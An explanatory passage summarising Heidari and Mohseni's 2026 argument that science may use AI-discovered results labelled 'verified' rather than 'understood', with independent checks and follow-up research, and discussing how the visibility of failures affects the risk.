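Scientists might also accept results that have passed a reliable check even if no person understands them. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) conditionally allow this in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, noting that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full explanation of how it works. Under their proposal, doctors could immediately use a treatment that AI discovers and trials confirm, but the scientific record would label it "verified" and not "understood", and researchers would prioritise explaining it.

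Heidari and Mohseni argue that the extra research is worth doing partly because it helps a community deal with errors. A community that understands a result can work out what went wrong when it fails. Otherwise, it has to rely on the system that produced the result. They also insist on some check that does not depend wholly on the AI systems being checked. A critic could object that science has always relied on things most of its members do not understand. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when scientists rely on human expertise, somebody in the community does understand and will answer questions.

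The risk depends on how visible a failure would be. An anaesthetist can see within minutes that a patient is still awake, without any theory of why the gas works. Doctors who prescribed opioids for chronic pain had no such signal. A treatment that nobody understands could stay in use for just as long if its failures were as hard to see.
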